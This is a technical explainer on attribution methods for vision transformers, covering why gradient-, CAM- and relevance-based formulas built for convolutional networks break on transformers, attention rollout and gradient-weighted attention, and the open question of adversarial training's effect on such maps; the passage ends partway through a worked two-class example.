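# Attribution methods for vision transformers, and whether the effects of adversarial training carry over to them

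## Attribution maps, vision transformers and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck", and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution map is an attempt to show which parts of the picture produced the score for one class. It is an array that gives each pixel, or each small square of pixels, a number for its contribution to that score. Engineers usually lay the map over the picture as a heat map to check, for instance, whether the model based the label "ship" on the hull or on the water around it.

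Researchers designed most attribution methods for convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition until about 2020. Vision transformers, the main alternative since then, process images differently. Adversarial training, which makes classifiers more robust to tiny malicious changes to their input, also alters the attribution maps of convolutional networks. It is hard to establish whether it does the same in vision transformers, partly because the usual formulas for the maps do not fit these models.

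### One image through two networks

Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it amounts to 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network applies small filters to this array. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of pixels at every position and writes the results into a new grid, called a feature map. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Later layers repeat these steps on the feature maps and shrink the grid. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, and each cell still corresponds to a region of the photograph. The final layers turn these feature maps into class scores.

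*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts the transformer, an architecture built for language, with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. With P = 16, the photograph yields 196 patches, again in a 14 × 14 arrangement. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, the patch token. In ViT-Base, a version with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, this vector also has 768 components. The model then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position vector to every token.

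The resulting 197 tokens pass through a stack of identical layers. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to mean zero and variance one across its components, then applies a learned scale and offset. MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. The terms after the plus signs are skip connections, which carry the tokens past a block unchanged, so the block only adds a correction.

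MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the one step that mixes information between patches. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, and the layer stacks these as the rows of Q, K and V. It then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

where d is the length of a query. Row i of QKᵀ holds the dot product of token i's query with the key of every token. Dividing by √d keeps those products in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. Token i therefore receives a weighted average of all the values. The 197 × 197 table of weights is the attention matrix. ViT-Base runs 12 such computations, or heads, side by side in every layer and combines their results. After the last layer, the model normalises the class token once more and reads the class scores from it alone.

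In a plain vision transformer, the original design, every patch can attend to every other patch in all layers, and the resolution stays the same throughout. Every layer of a convolutional network has neighbourhood structure built in, but a plain vision transformer uses it almost only when cutting the image into patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

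### Formulas for attribution

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class c on image x, taken before the final softmax that converts scores into probabilities. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of this score with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for it by way of the linear model. If $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map takes the largest magnitude over the three colour channels k of the pixel in row i and column j:

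$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right| .$$

A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which is not quite the same as the pixel's contribution to the score.

Gradient times input comes a step closer to contribution. It gives pixel value i the score

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} ,$$

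which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate fails where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods assign the input no credit, although it is responsible for the whole output.

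Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image x′, typically a black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same map. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with a given list of such properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that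 each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The map also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets zero attribution.

Grad-CAM stays away from the pixels and works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, one can expect the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. Let $A^k$ be the k-th feature map, with Z cells. The method averages the gradient over the cells to get one weight per map, then sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

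$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big) .$$

For VGG, Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells. The map is less detailed than one from guided backpropagation, a pixel-level variant of the gradient method, but more specific to the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical maps for the two classes from guided backpropagation, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for one class and the dog for the other.

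Relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass. With $a_j$ for the activation of neuron j, $\theta_{jk}$ for the weight from j to neuron k in the next layer, and r for relevance, a common version of the rule is

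$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\theta_{jk}}{\eta + \sum_{j'} a_{j'}\theta_{j'k}}\; r_k .$$

If neuron k has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The scores passed to the inputs sum to the neuron's own score, which is called the conservation property. It holds exactly only without the constant η (usually written ε), which prevents division by numbers near zero but absorbs a little relevance. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, report that for convolutional networks with ReLUs the rule amounts to a slightly modified gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the rule violates implementation invariance, because the division depends on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes.

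### Adversarial training

A change too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer with high probability. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by training on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss (the measure of its error) as much as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

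$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] .$$

The inner maximization searches for the most damaging change δ to an image x with label y. The outer minimization adjusts the model's parameters θ to limit the damage from that change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Starting from the image or a random point near it, PGD moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value beyond the limit back within it. It repeats this process, commonly between ten and forty times. To check whether PGD misses much worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other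 gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes, but it does not prove that none exist.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript ∞ in the formula means that it applies to each colour value separately. Digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most software rescales to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 4/255 therefore lets each value change by at most four steps, about 1.6 per cent of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. An attack can change all 150,528 values of the photograph at once, each in the direction that does the most damage. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent against their strongest attacks.

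PGD perturbs an image using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The simplest attribution map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the same pixels, so training a network to resist PGD is very likely to change the map too.

### What counts as a good map

No one can look up the correct attribution map for a decision, so researchers rely on partial tests.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. The common test removes the pixels with the highest scores and records how fast the model's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this kind of test because an image with missing pixels looks unlike the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. ROAD ("remove and debias"), a later version, reduces this problem by filling the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels.

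Localisation is how much of the map falls on the labelled object. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest point lands on the object. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (2024), Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues instead divided the mean score inside a hand-drawn outline of the object by the mean score outside it. Both measures penalise a map for marking the background, even when the map is correct because the model used the background.

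Sparsity is the concentration of the scores on few pixels. Its usual measure is the Gini index, familiar from statistics on income. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, sort the absolute scores of a map φ with d entries from smallest to largest and compute

$$G(\varphi) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\varphi|_{(k)}}{\|\varphi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d} .$$

Four equal scores give 0. If only one of the four is nonzero, they give 0.75, and a map the size of a photograph with only one nonzero score gives almost 1.

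Stability comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Input-side stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the predicted class does not. Bhusal and colleagues add random noise to an image and measure the structural similarity of the maps before and after, so higher is better. Output-side stability sets the change in the map against the change in the model's output scores. Their measure, relative output stability, is

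$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\,(\varphi(x)-\varphi(x'))/\varphi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|S(x)-S(x')\|,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\big)} ,$$

where x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, S(x) is the list of all class scores, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Lower is better here. The formula has two side effects. A model whose scores barely react to small changes has a small denominator, so it can get a worse value even if its maps move no more than another model's. And since the numerator divides by φ(x) entry by entry, a sparse map full of scores near zero can produce very large ratios from trifling changes.

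A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on another. A method that returned the same small spot in the centre of every picture would produce maps that were very sparse, perfectly stable against noise and well localised on photographs with the object in the middle, yet they would reveal nothing about the model. Conversely, a faithful map can expose a shortcut that people would rather the model had not taken, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. Tests also conflict in practice. In the convolutional networks of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made maps sparser and steadier under noise but worsened their output-side stability.

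### The open question

Santos and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training under six attribution methods and found markedly different maps, but all their models were convolutional networks. They wrote that they had "no doubts" that their approach could extend to vision transformers, but said this would require attribution formulations specific to transformers, for which they pointed to 2021 work by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

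They were confident in the approach of training models in different ways and comparing the maps, but it might not give the same results on a transformer. Adversarial training alone might produce the sparser, steadier maps, or they might depend on local filters and a spatial grid, which a plain vision transformer lacks. A negative result would also be ambiguous, because an unsuitable attribution formula could hide a real effect.

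The question was still open in March 2026, when Bhusal and colleagues wrote that one limitation of their study was that it covered only convolutional architectures. They called evaluating larger settings and modern models such as transformers an important next step, especially because adversarial training can behave differently at scale.

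## Why formulas made for convolutional networks fail on transformers

An attribution formula can fail on a transformer in two ways. Sometimes it cannot be computed, because the model lacks a part that the formula refers to. More often it produces a misleading map, because an assumption behind it no longer holds. The second failure is more harmful, because the misleading map looks as plausible as any other.

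CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, requires a network that averages each final feature map into one number and passes the averages to a linear classifier, as Eshghi and colleagues explain. It then uses the classifier's weights to weight the maps. A plain vision transformer reads the class from the class token, so it has no such weights for CAM to use. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapted several attribution methods to ViT-Base but left out CAM and relevance propagation because they had no direct extensions.

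Relevance propagation fails partly because of software. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tried the version in the common software library Captum on seven transformers and one convolutional network. It ran on none of them because every model contained at least one module that Captum did not support. Formulas made for the plain transformer design can also fail on newer transformers. For example, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, needs a class token, and six of the seven transformers have none.

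### What doubling the input does

Gradient times input has a useful property in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums). Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, since weighted sums double and the ReLU only decides which of them to set to zero. In general $S(tx) = t\,S(x)$ for any positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

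$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S(x).$$

The scores therefore sum to the output, which is the conservation property for the network as a whole. For example, if S = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), then at the point (3, 1) the output is 5, the derivatives are 2 and −1, and the scores are 6 and −1, which sum to 5. Real convolutional networks have bias terms, so their totals differ from the output by the biases' contribution. Batch normalisation, which many of them use, causes no further problem because after training it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed constants.

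Layer normalisation is different, because it computes its scaling factor afresh from every token. The token (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). The token (6, 2) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and it also becomes (1, −1). Since doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, $S(tx) = S(x)$, and the same differentiation now gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 0 .$$

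At the input of layer normalisation, the gradient times input scores sum to zero whatever the class score. If a token has only two components, every derivative is also zero. Longer tokens have nonzero scores that cancel. For the token (9, 3, 3, 1), the first normalised component is 5/3, and gradient times input gives the four input components scores of 1/6, −1/9, −1/9 and 1/18. A reader of the map would conclude that the two middle components reduced the output by as much as the outer two increased it, but the cancellation comes from the normalisation and would occur for any token.

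Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general statement. They write $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ for the relevance of an input, with f as the network's output, and include the small constant ε that layer normalisation adds to the variance to avoid division by zero. (It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) If y is the normalised version of x, then

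$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) .$$

Ali and colleagues analyze the two steps of layer normalization separately in their proof. Subtracting the mean conserves relevance, because the result doubles when the input doubles. Dividing by the standard deviation can remove almost all of it, which they call a "relevance collapse". With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

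The scores at the pixels need not sum to zero, because skip connections carry tokens past the normalisation inside each block. Suppose a block turns the tokens z into z + B(z), where B starts with a layer normalisation. Scaling z does not change B(z), so the path through B adds nothing to the total at the block's input. That total therefore equals the total at the block's output minus the block's own contribution. In ViT-Base the final normalisation sets the total to zero, so the total at the first layer's tokens is the negative of the sum of all the blocks' contributions. This gives no reason to read the scores as shares of the class score.

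### Products of two variable quantities

Self-attention breaks conservation in another way. A convolutional layer multiplies activations by weights that stay fixed after training, whereas an attention head multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving an output of 2. The output's derivative is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value, so multiplying each factor by its derivative gives both a score of 2. The scores sum to 4, twice the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) includes a related lemma about relevance propagation, which states that adding two variable tensors conserves relevance but multiplying them generally does not.

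A real attention head also has a softmax, which changes the size of the error. Ali and colleagues write the output for token j as $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, where the softmax computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the match $q_{ij}$ between the key of token i and the query of token j. With x for the tokens that supply keys and values and x′ for those that supply queries (the same tokens in self-attention), gradient times input obeys

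$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} .$$

The last term is the error. It is zero if the matches are uncorrelated with the tokens, but Ali and colleagues point out that this is unlikely because the matches are computed from those tokens.

Gradient times input can assign an attention head more relevance than the head's output. Suppose a token with query 1 attends to two tokens, one with key and value 0 and the other with key and value 1.1. The softmax gives them weights of about ¼ and ¾, so the output is 0.83. Gradient times input assigns 1.05 to the token with value 1.1 and 0.23 to the attending token, a total of 1.28, which is over 50 per cent too much. In another head the error may be negative, so the map can exaggerate the relevance of some heads and understate that of others.

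Ali and colleagues compared the output with the sum of the attribution scores on two models, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that classifies handwritten digits. On the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output. They then tested the ranking by adding parts to an empty input, highest scores first, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On the digits, plain gradient times input reached 0.942, compared with 0.948 for rules that restore conservation and 0.324 for a random order. On the film reviews, it reached 0.847, compared with 0.908 for the rules that restore conservation, and correcting the normalisation alone accounted for nearly all of the gain.

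The scores in a map can evidently add up to a badly wrong total and still be ranked almost correctly. When a formula's assumption fails, its scores are not shares of the output, but only testing can show how bad the map is in practice. Neither model was a standard vision transformer. The digit model, for example, was a two-layer graph transformer that received each image as a network of irregular patches.

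Integrated gradients remains complete on transformers, because completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and does not depend on ReLUs. With a baseline of zeros, it equals gradient times input on a bias-free ReLU network, because the gradient is constant along the path from baseline to input, but the two methods give different attributions on a transformer.

### Negative activations and skip connections

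Relevance propagation also has difficulty with the negative activations in transformers. A common version of the rule for ReLU networks keeps only the positive part of every activation and weight, which suits activations that are never negative. Most transformers replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function that dips slightly below zero (GELU(−1) is about −0.16). Layer normalisation also routinely produces negative values. An activation of −2 multiplied by a weight of −3 contributes +6 to the next neuron, but the rule sets both factors to zero and gives that input no relevance.

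A version that accepts negative values can produce unstable scores when the values added at a skip connection nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues construct an example in which the relevance scores explode although their sum stays correct. Suppose the skip path carries 1,000 and the block adds −999, giving 1. If the result has a relevance of 1, proportional division sends 1,000 to the skip path and −999 to the block. Conservation holds exactly, but a tiny change in either number would change the map enormously. Because conservation alone does not make a map trustworthy, formulas designed for transformers also have to keep the individual scores within bounds.

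### Grad-CAM without an averaged grid

Grad-CAM's single averaged weight per feature map is exactly right for a network whose score is itself an average over the grid:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} .$$

When a network ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as ResNet-50 does, the derivative of the class score with respect to each cell of map k is $w_k^c/Z$, where $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight for map k and class c, and Z is the number of cells. Because this derivative is the same at every cell, Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it over the map, and the weighted maps show each cell's contribution to the score up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM is already an approximation for VGG, another convolutional network, because VGG's final layers can weight the cells differently.

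A plain vision transformer computes its scores from the class token alone. The patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero, Grad-CAM's weights are all zero, and its map is blank. Users therefore have to attach Grad-CAM at an earlier point. Nishankar and colleagues use the normalisation at the start of the last layer, the standard choice in their software. The tokens there supply the keys and values from which the class token gathers information for the last time. The user drops the class token, puts the patch tokens back into their grid, and treats the grid as a stack of feature maps.

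Once adapted, Grad-CAM runs on a transformer, but its result no longer means the same thing. In an attention head in the last layer, the gradient that reaches a patch through its value vector is proportional to the attention weight from the class token to that patch. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all patches and applies the same average to each one. A patch with an attention weight near zero therefore gets a high score if its token has large values in the right components, even though the patch contributes almost nothing at this point. The map also leaves out the information the class token gathered in the eleven earlier layers, which reaches the classifier through the skip connections.

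The grid is also less reliable in transformers. Convolution ties each cell to a neighbourhood in the image, but a patch token has exchanged information with the whole image in every layer before the last. Its grid position shows where it started, but its current content may have come from elsewhere.

The missing gradient is a problem for transformers with a class token, but not for the many newer ones that average a final spatial grid. The grids in these newer models are often coarse, however. Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three such models and traced them to final grids of 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels after enlargement. They also attribute the instability of Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives, to the failed averaging assumption. Ordinary Grad-CAM still located objects well on ViT-Base in their benchmark, another case in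 which the method worked despite a broken assumption.

### Patch grids and noise in the gradient

The plain input gradient does not have to sum to any particular total, so the failure of conservation does not affect it. It still correctly measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but on vision transformers it often looks like a noisy grid.

The grid pattern in a vision transformer's pixel gradients comes from cutting the image into patches. If E is the linear map that turns a patch's pixel values into a token, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score at token i, then the gradient at the pixels of patch i is $E^\top g_i$. Every patch uses the same E, so patterns in E can recur in patch after patch. No pixel belongs to two patches, so neighbouring pixels on either side of a border get their gradients from different tokens. In most convolutional networks, the first layer applies its filters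 to overlapping regions, so neighbouring pixels share many of the terms in their gradients.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two convolutional networks with ViT-Base, all trained the same way on a set of photographs. It used gradients to map the link between a test prediction and the pixels of a training image, and the transformer's maps consistently showed a patchwise structure. The paper adds that patch size limits the resolution of such maps and that scores often look uniform within a patch. The formula allows detail inside each patch, though, because in ViT-Base both the patch and the token have 768 components.

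For the noise, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, offer an explanation that starts from the form of the layers. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where the matrix-like operator L(X) itself depends on the input. For attention, L(X) contains the attention weights; for layer normalisation, it contains the scaling factors. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

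$$D_XF = L(X) + \big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X .$$

The part L(X) is what the layer does to this input. The other part describes how the operator would change if the input changed. In the product 0.5 × 4, L(X) corresponds to the score of the value, and the other part to the score of the attention weight.

Wróbel and colleagues argue that the change in the operator can dominate the gradient even when the operator is almost constant. For example, L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within one per cent of 1, but near x = 1 its variation adds between −10 and 10 to the derivative of L(x)x. They support the argument with a toy function of this kind and example maps from trained transformers, which make the mechanism plausible but don't establish how much of the noise it causes. Their method discards the variation, but grid patterns remain, which they remove in a separate step. The grid and the noise therefore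 appear to have partly different causes.

Adversarial training defends against PGD attacks, which follow the full gradient, including the part that comes from changes in the attention weights. A formula that discards this part shows more clearly what the layers did to the image, but it could also hide some of what the training changed.

### Background tokens with large norms

Some artefacts come from the model rather than the attribution formula. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) described patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest, roughly the top two per cent by norm. They tend to sit in uniform areas such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues tested how well they could recover a patch's position and pixels from its token, and how well they could classify the whole image from a single token. They concluded that high-norm tokens hold little information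 about their own patch and much about the whole image. On their account, large models reuse redundant patches as storage. Their remedy was to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, to take over this role.

A method that stops at the tokens, as Grad-CAM does, may highlight a patch of empty sky because the model stored a summary of the image in that patch's token. The map would correctly identify an important token but wrongly suggest that the sky's pixels mattered. Applying Grad-CAM after a layer normalisation makes the token vectors more similar in length but does not restore the lost local information.

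In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models and confirmed only part of it. They used 5,000 images to measure how closely each patch resembled its four neighbours. In DINOv2-G, the large model at the centre of the original study, patches with high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little information. But high-norm tokens were not limited to large models. Some models with fewer than 300 million parameters had them, and the smaller of two related models had at least as many as the larger. In DINOv2-L, they also found patches that drew extreme attention from the class token without having a large norm. Checking only the norms would miss these patches, although they distort any map built on attention weights.

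*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced high-norm tokens to the activations of particular neurons and removed them from the image patches by editing those activations, without retraining the model. This is good evidence that the tokens come from the model's computation and not from the way researchers draw the maps. Two transformers trained differently could therefore produce different maps under the same formula because one has more of these tokens, so anyone comparing ordinary with adversarial training would need to check for them in both models.

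## Formulas that trace attention between patches

Patches in a plain vision transformer exchange information only through attention, and the model computes all its attention matrices for every prediction, so these matrices are convenient for building attribution maps. The earliest maps displayed one matrix. Later methods multiplied the matrices of all layers together, and then weighted them by gradients to connect them to a particular class.

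### Raw attention and rollout

Raw attention, the simplest map, takes the class token's row of the last attention matrix and averages it over the heads. It then drops the class token's weight on itself and arranges the other 196 weights on the 14 × 14 patch grid. The map uses only the last of twelve layers, where each patch token already contains information from elsewhere in the image.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the problem on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether its verb should be singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention to each word was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29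 in the last.

Their main remedy, attention rollout, treats each layer as if it did nothing but average the tokens and add the skip connection. If V stands for the tokens and A for the attention matrix, the layer's output is then V + AV = (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of A + I sums to 2, so halving it gives an average again. Chaining the layers gives

$$R_\ell = \tfrac12\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I ,$$

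with $A_\ell$ averaged over the heads of layer $\ell$. Each entry of $R_\ell$ adds up all the paths from one input token to one token in layer $\ell$, and a path counts for the product of the weights along it. The class token's row after the last layer is the map.

Take a model with a class token, two patches and two layers. In the first layer, every token gives a weight of 0.2 to the class token, 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.6 to patch 2. With the tokens in that order,

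$$R_1 = \tfrac12(A_1 + I) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3\\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2, so its row of ½(A₂ + I) is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying this row by R₁ gives (0.40, 0.25, 0.35). Raw attention in the last layer is three times as high for patch 1 as for patch 2, but rollout scores patch 2 higher because every token attended mostly to patch 2 in the first layer.

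On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. In the example, attention flow gives 0.5 for patch 1 and 0.7 for patch 2. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

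They tested rollout on ViT-Base, using 4,276 photographs with outlined objects from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They marked every pixel with an above-average score as part of the object. They then computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the marked region and the true one divided by the area they cover together. Rollout scored 55.4 per cent and raw attention 46.4 per cent.

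The formula for rollout contains only attention matrices, which the model computes before it produces any class score. Because $S_c$ does not appear in the formula, the map is the same for every class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout cannot show the evidence for "cat" separately. It also cannot distinguish support for a class from evidence against it, since attention weights are never negative. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which analyses rollout in regression models, therefore interprets it as a description of propagation through attention and not of how the tokens themselves evolve.

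### Weighting attention by the decision

Chefer and colleagues made the map depend on the class by giving every attention weight a score of its own. Let $G_\ell$ be the derivative of the output for class c with respect to the attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ the relevance that those weights receive when relevance propagation starts from class c. Their 2020 formula is

$$R_\ell = \Big(I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(G_\ell \odot r_\ell)^+\big]\Big)R_{\ell-1} .$$

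The symbol ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. A head that matters little for the class contributes little, whereas rollout weights every head equally.

Chefer and colleagues had to modify the relevance step before it could run on a transformer. To handle negative activations, they keep every positive product of activation and weight, including products of two negative numbers. At skip connections and matrix products, they rescale the two inputs' shares of the relevance so that neither share is negative or exceeds the relevance being divided. If a skip path carries 1,000 and a block adds −999, the rescaled shares are 1000/1999 and 999/1999, about half each, instead of 1,000 and −999. This keeps the scores from exploding, but they no longer show that the block counteracted the skip path.

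The method reached an mIoU of 62.0 per cent on the segmentation test. Chefer and colleagues also ran two removal tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, masking pixels step by step and measuring the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. When the highest-scored pixels are removed first, a lower area is better, and their method scored 17.0 against 20.1 for rollout. When the lowest-scored pixels are removed first, a higher area is better, and their method scored 54.2 against 53.1 for rollout.

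A variant of the method that used only the last layer, without tracing through earlier ones, still reached an mIoU of 59.9, well above rollout's 55.4. Another variant, which replaced the gradient with the plain attention weight but kept the relevance, also reached 59.9. The gain therefore seems to depend more on how the method scores the weights within a layer than on how it chains the layers.

The same group soon dropped the relevance step. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the attention weight itself in its place:

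$$R_\ell = \Big(I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(G_\ell \odot A_\ell)^+\big]\Big)R_{\ell-1} .$$

The simpler rule is much easier to program, because it only has to read out the attention matrices and their gradients, while relevance propagation needs a special version of every layer. It also performs about as well on ViT-Base. When the maps were computed for the correct class, its area was slightly better for removing the lowest scores first (55.7, against 55.0 for relevance propagation) and slightly worse for removing the highest first (16.7 against 16.0).

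The 2021 paper mainly covers models with more than one kind of attention and adds further rules for them. One test used DETR, an object detector, on 5,000 images from the COCO collection. The maps served as object outlines, and the new rules reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for an adapted version of the 2020 method and 0.1 for rollout. These scores depended on a lenient criterion that accepted an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5.

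### The small example with two classes

Suppose patch 1 shows a cat, patch 2 shows a dog, and each layer has one head. For the class "cat", let the derivative be 1 for every weight on patch 1, −1 for every weight on patch 2, and 0 for weights on the class token. For "dog", let it be 0.5 for weights on patch 1, 1 for weights on patch 2, and 0 for weights on the class token.

For "cat", the products of gradient and attention on patch 1 are 0.2 in the first layer and 0.6 in the second. The products on patch 2 are negative, so the rule sets them to zero. Patch 1 contributes 0.2 to the class token directly in the first layer and 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 through its own token in the second. Its total score is 0.92, and patch 2's is 0.

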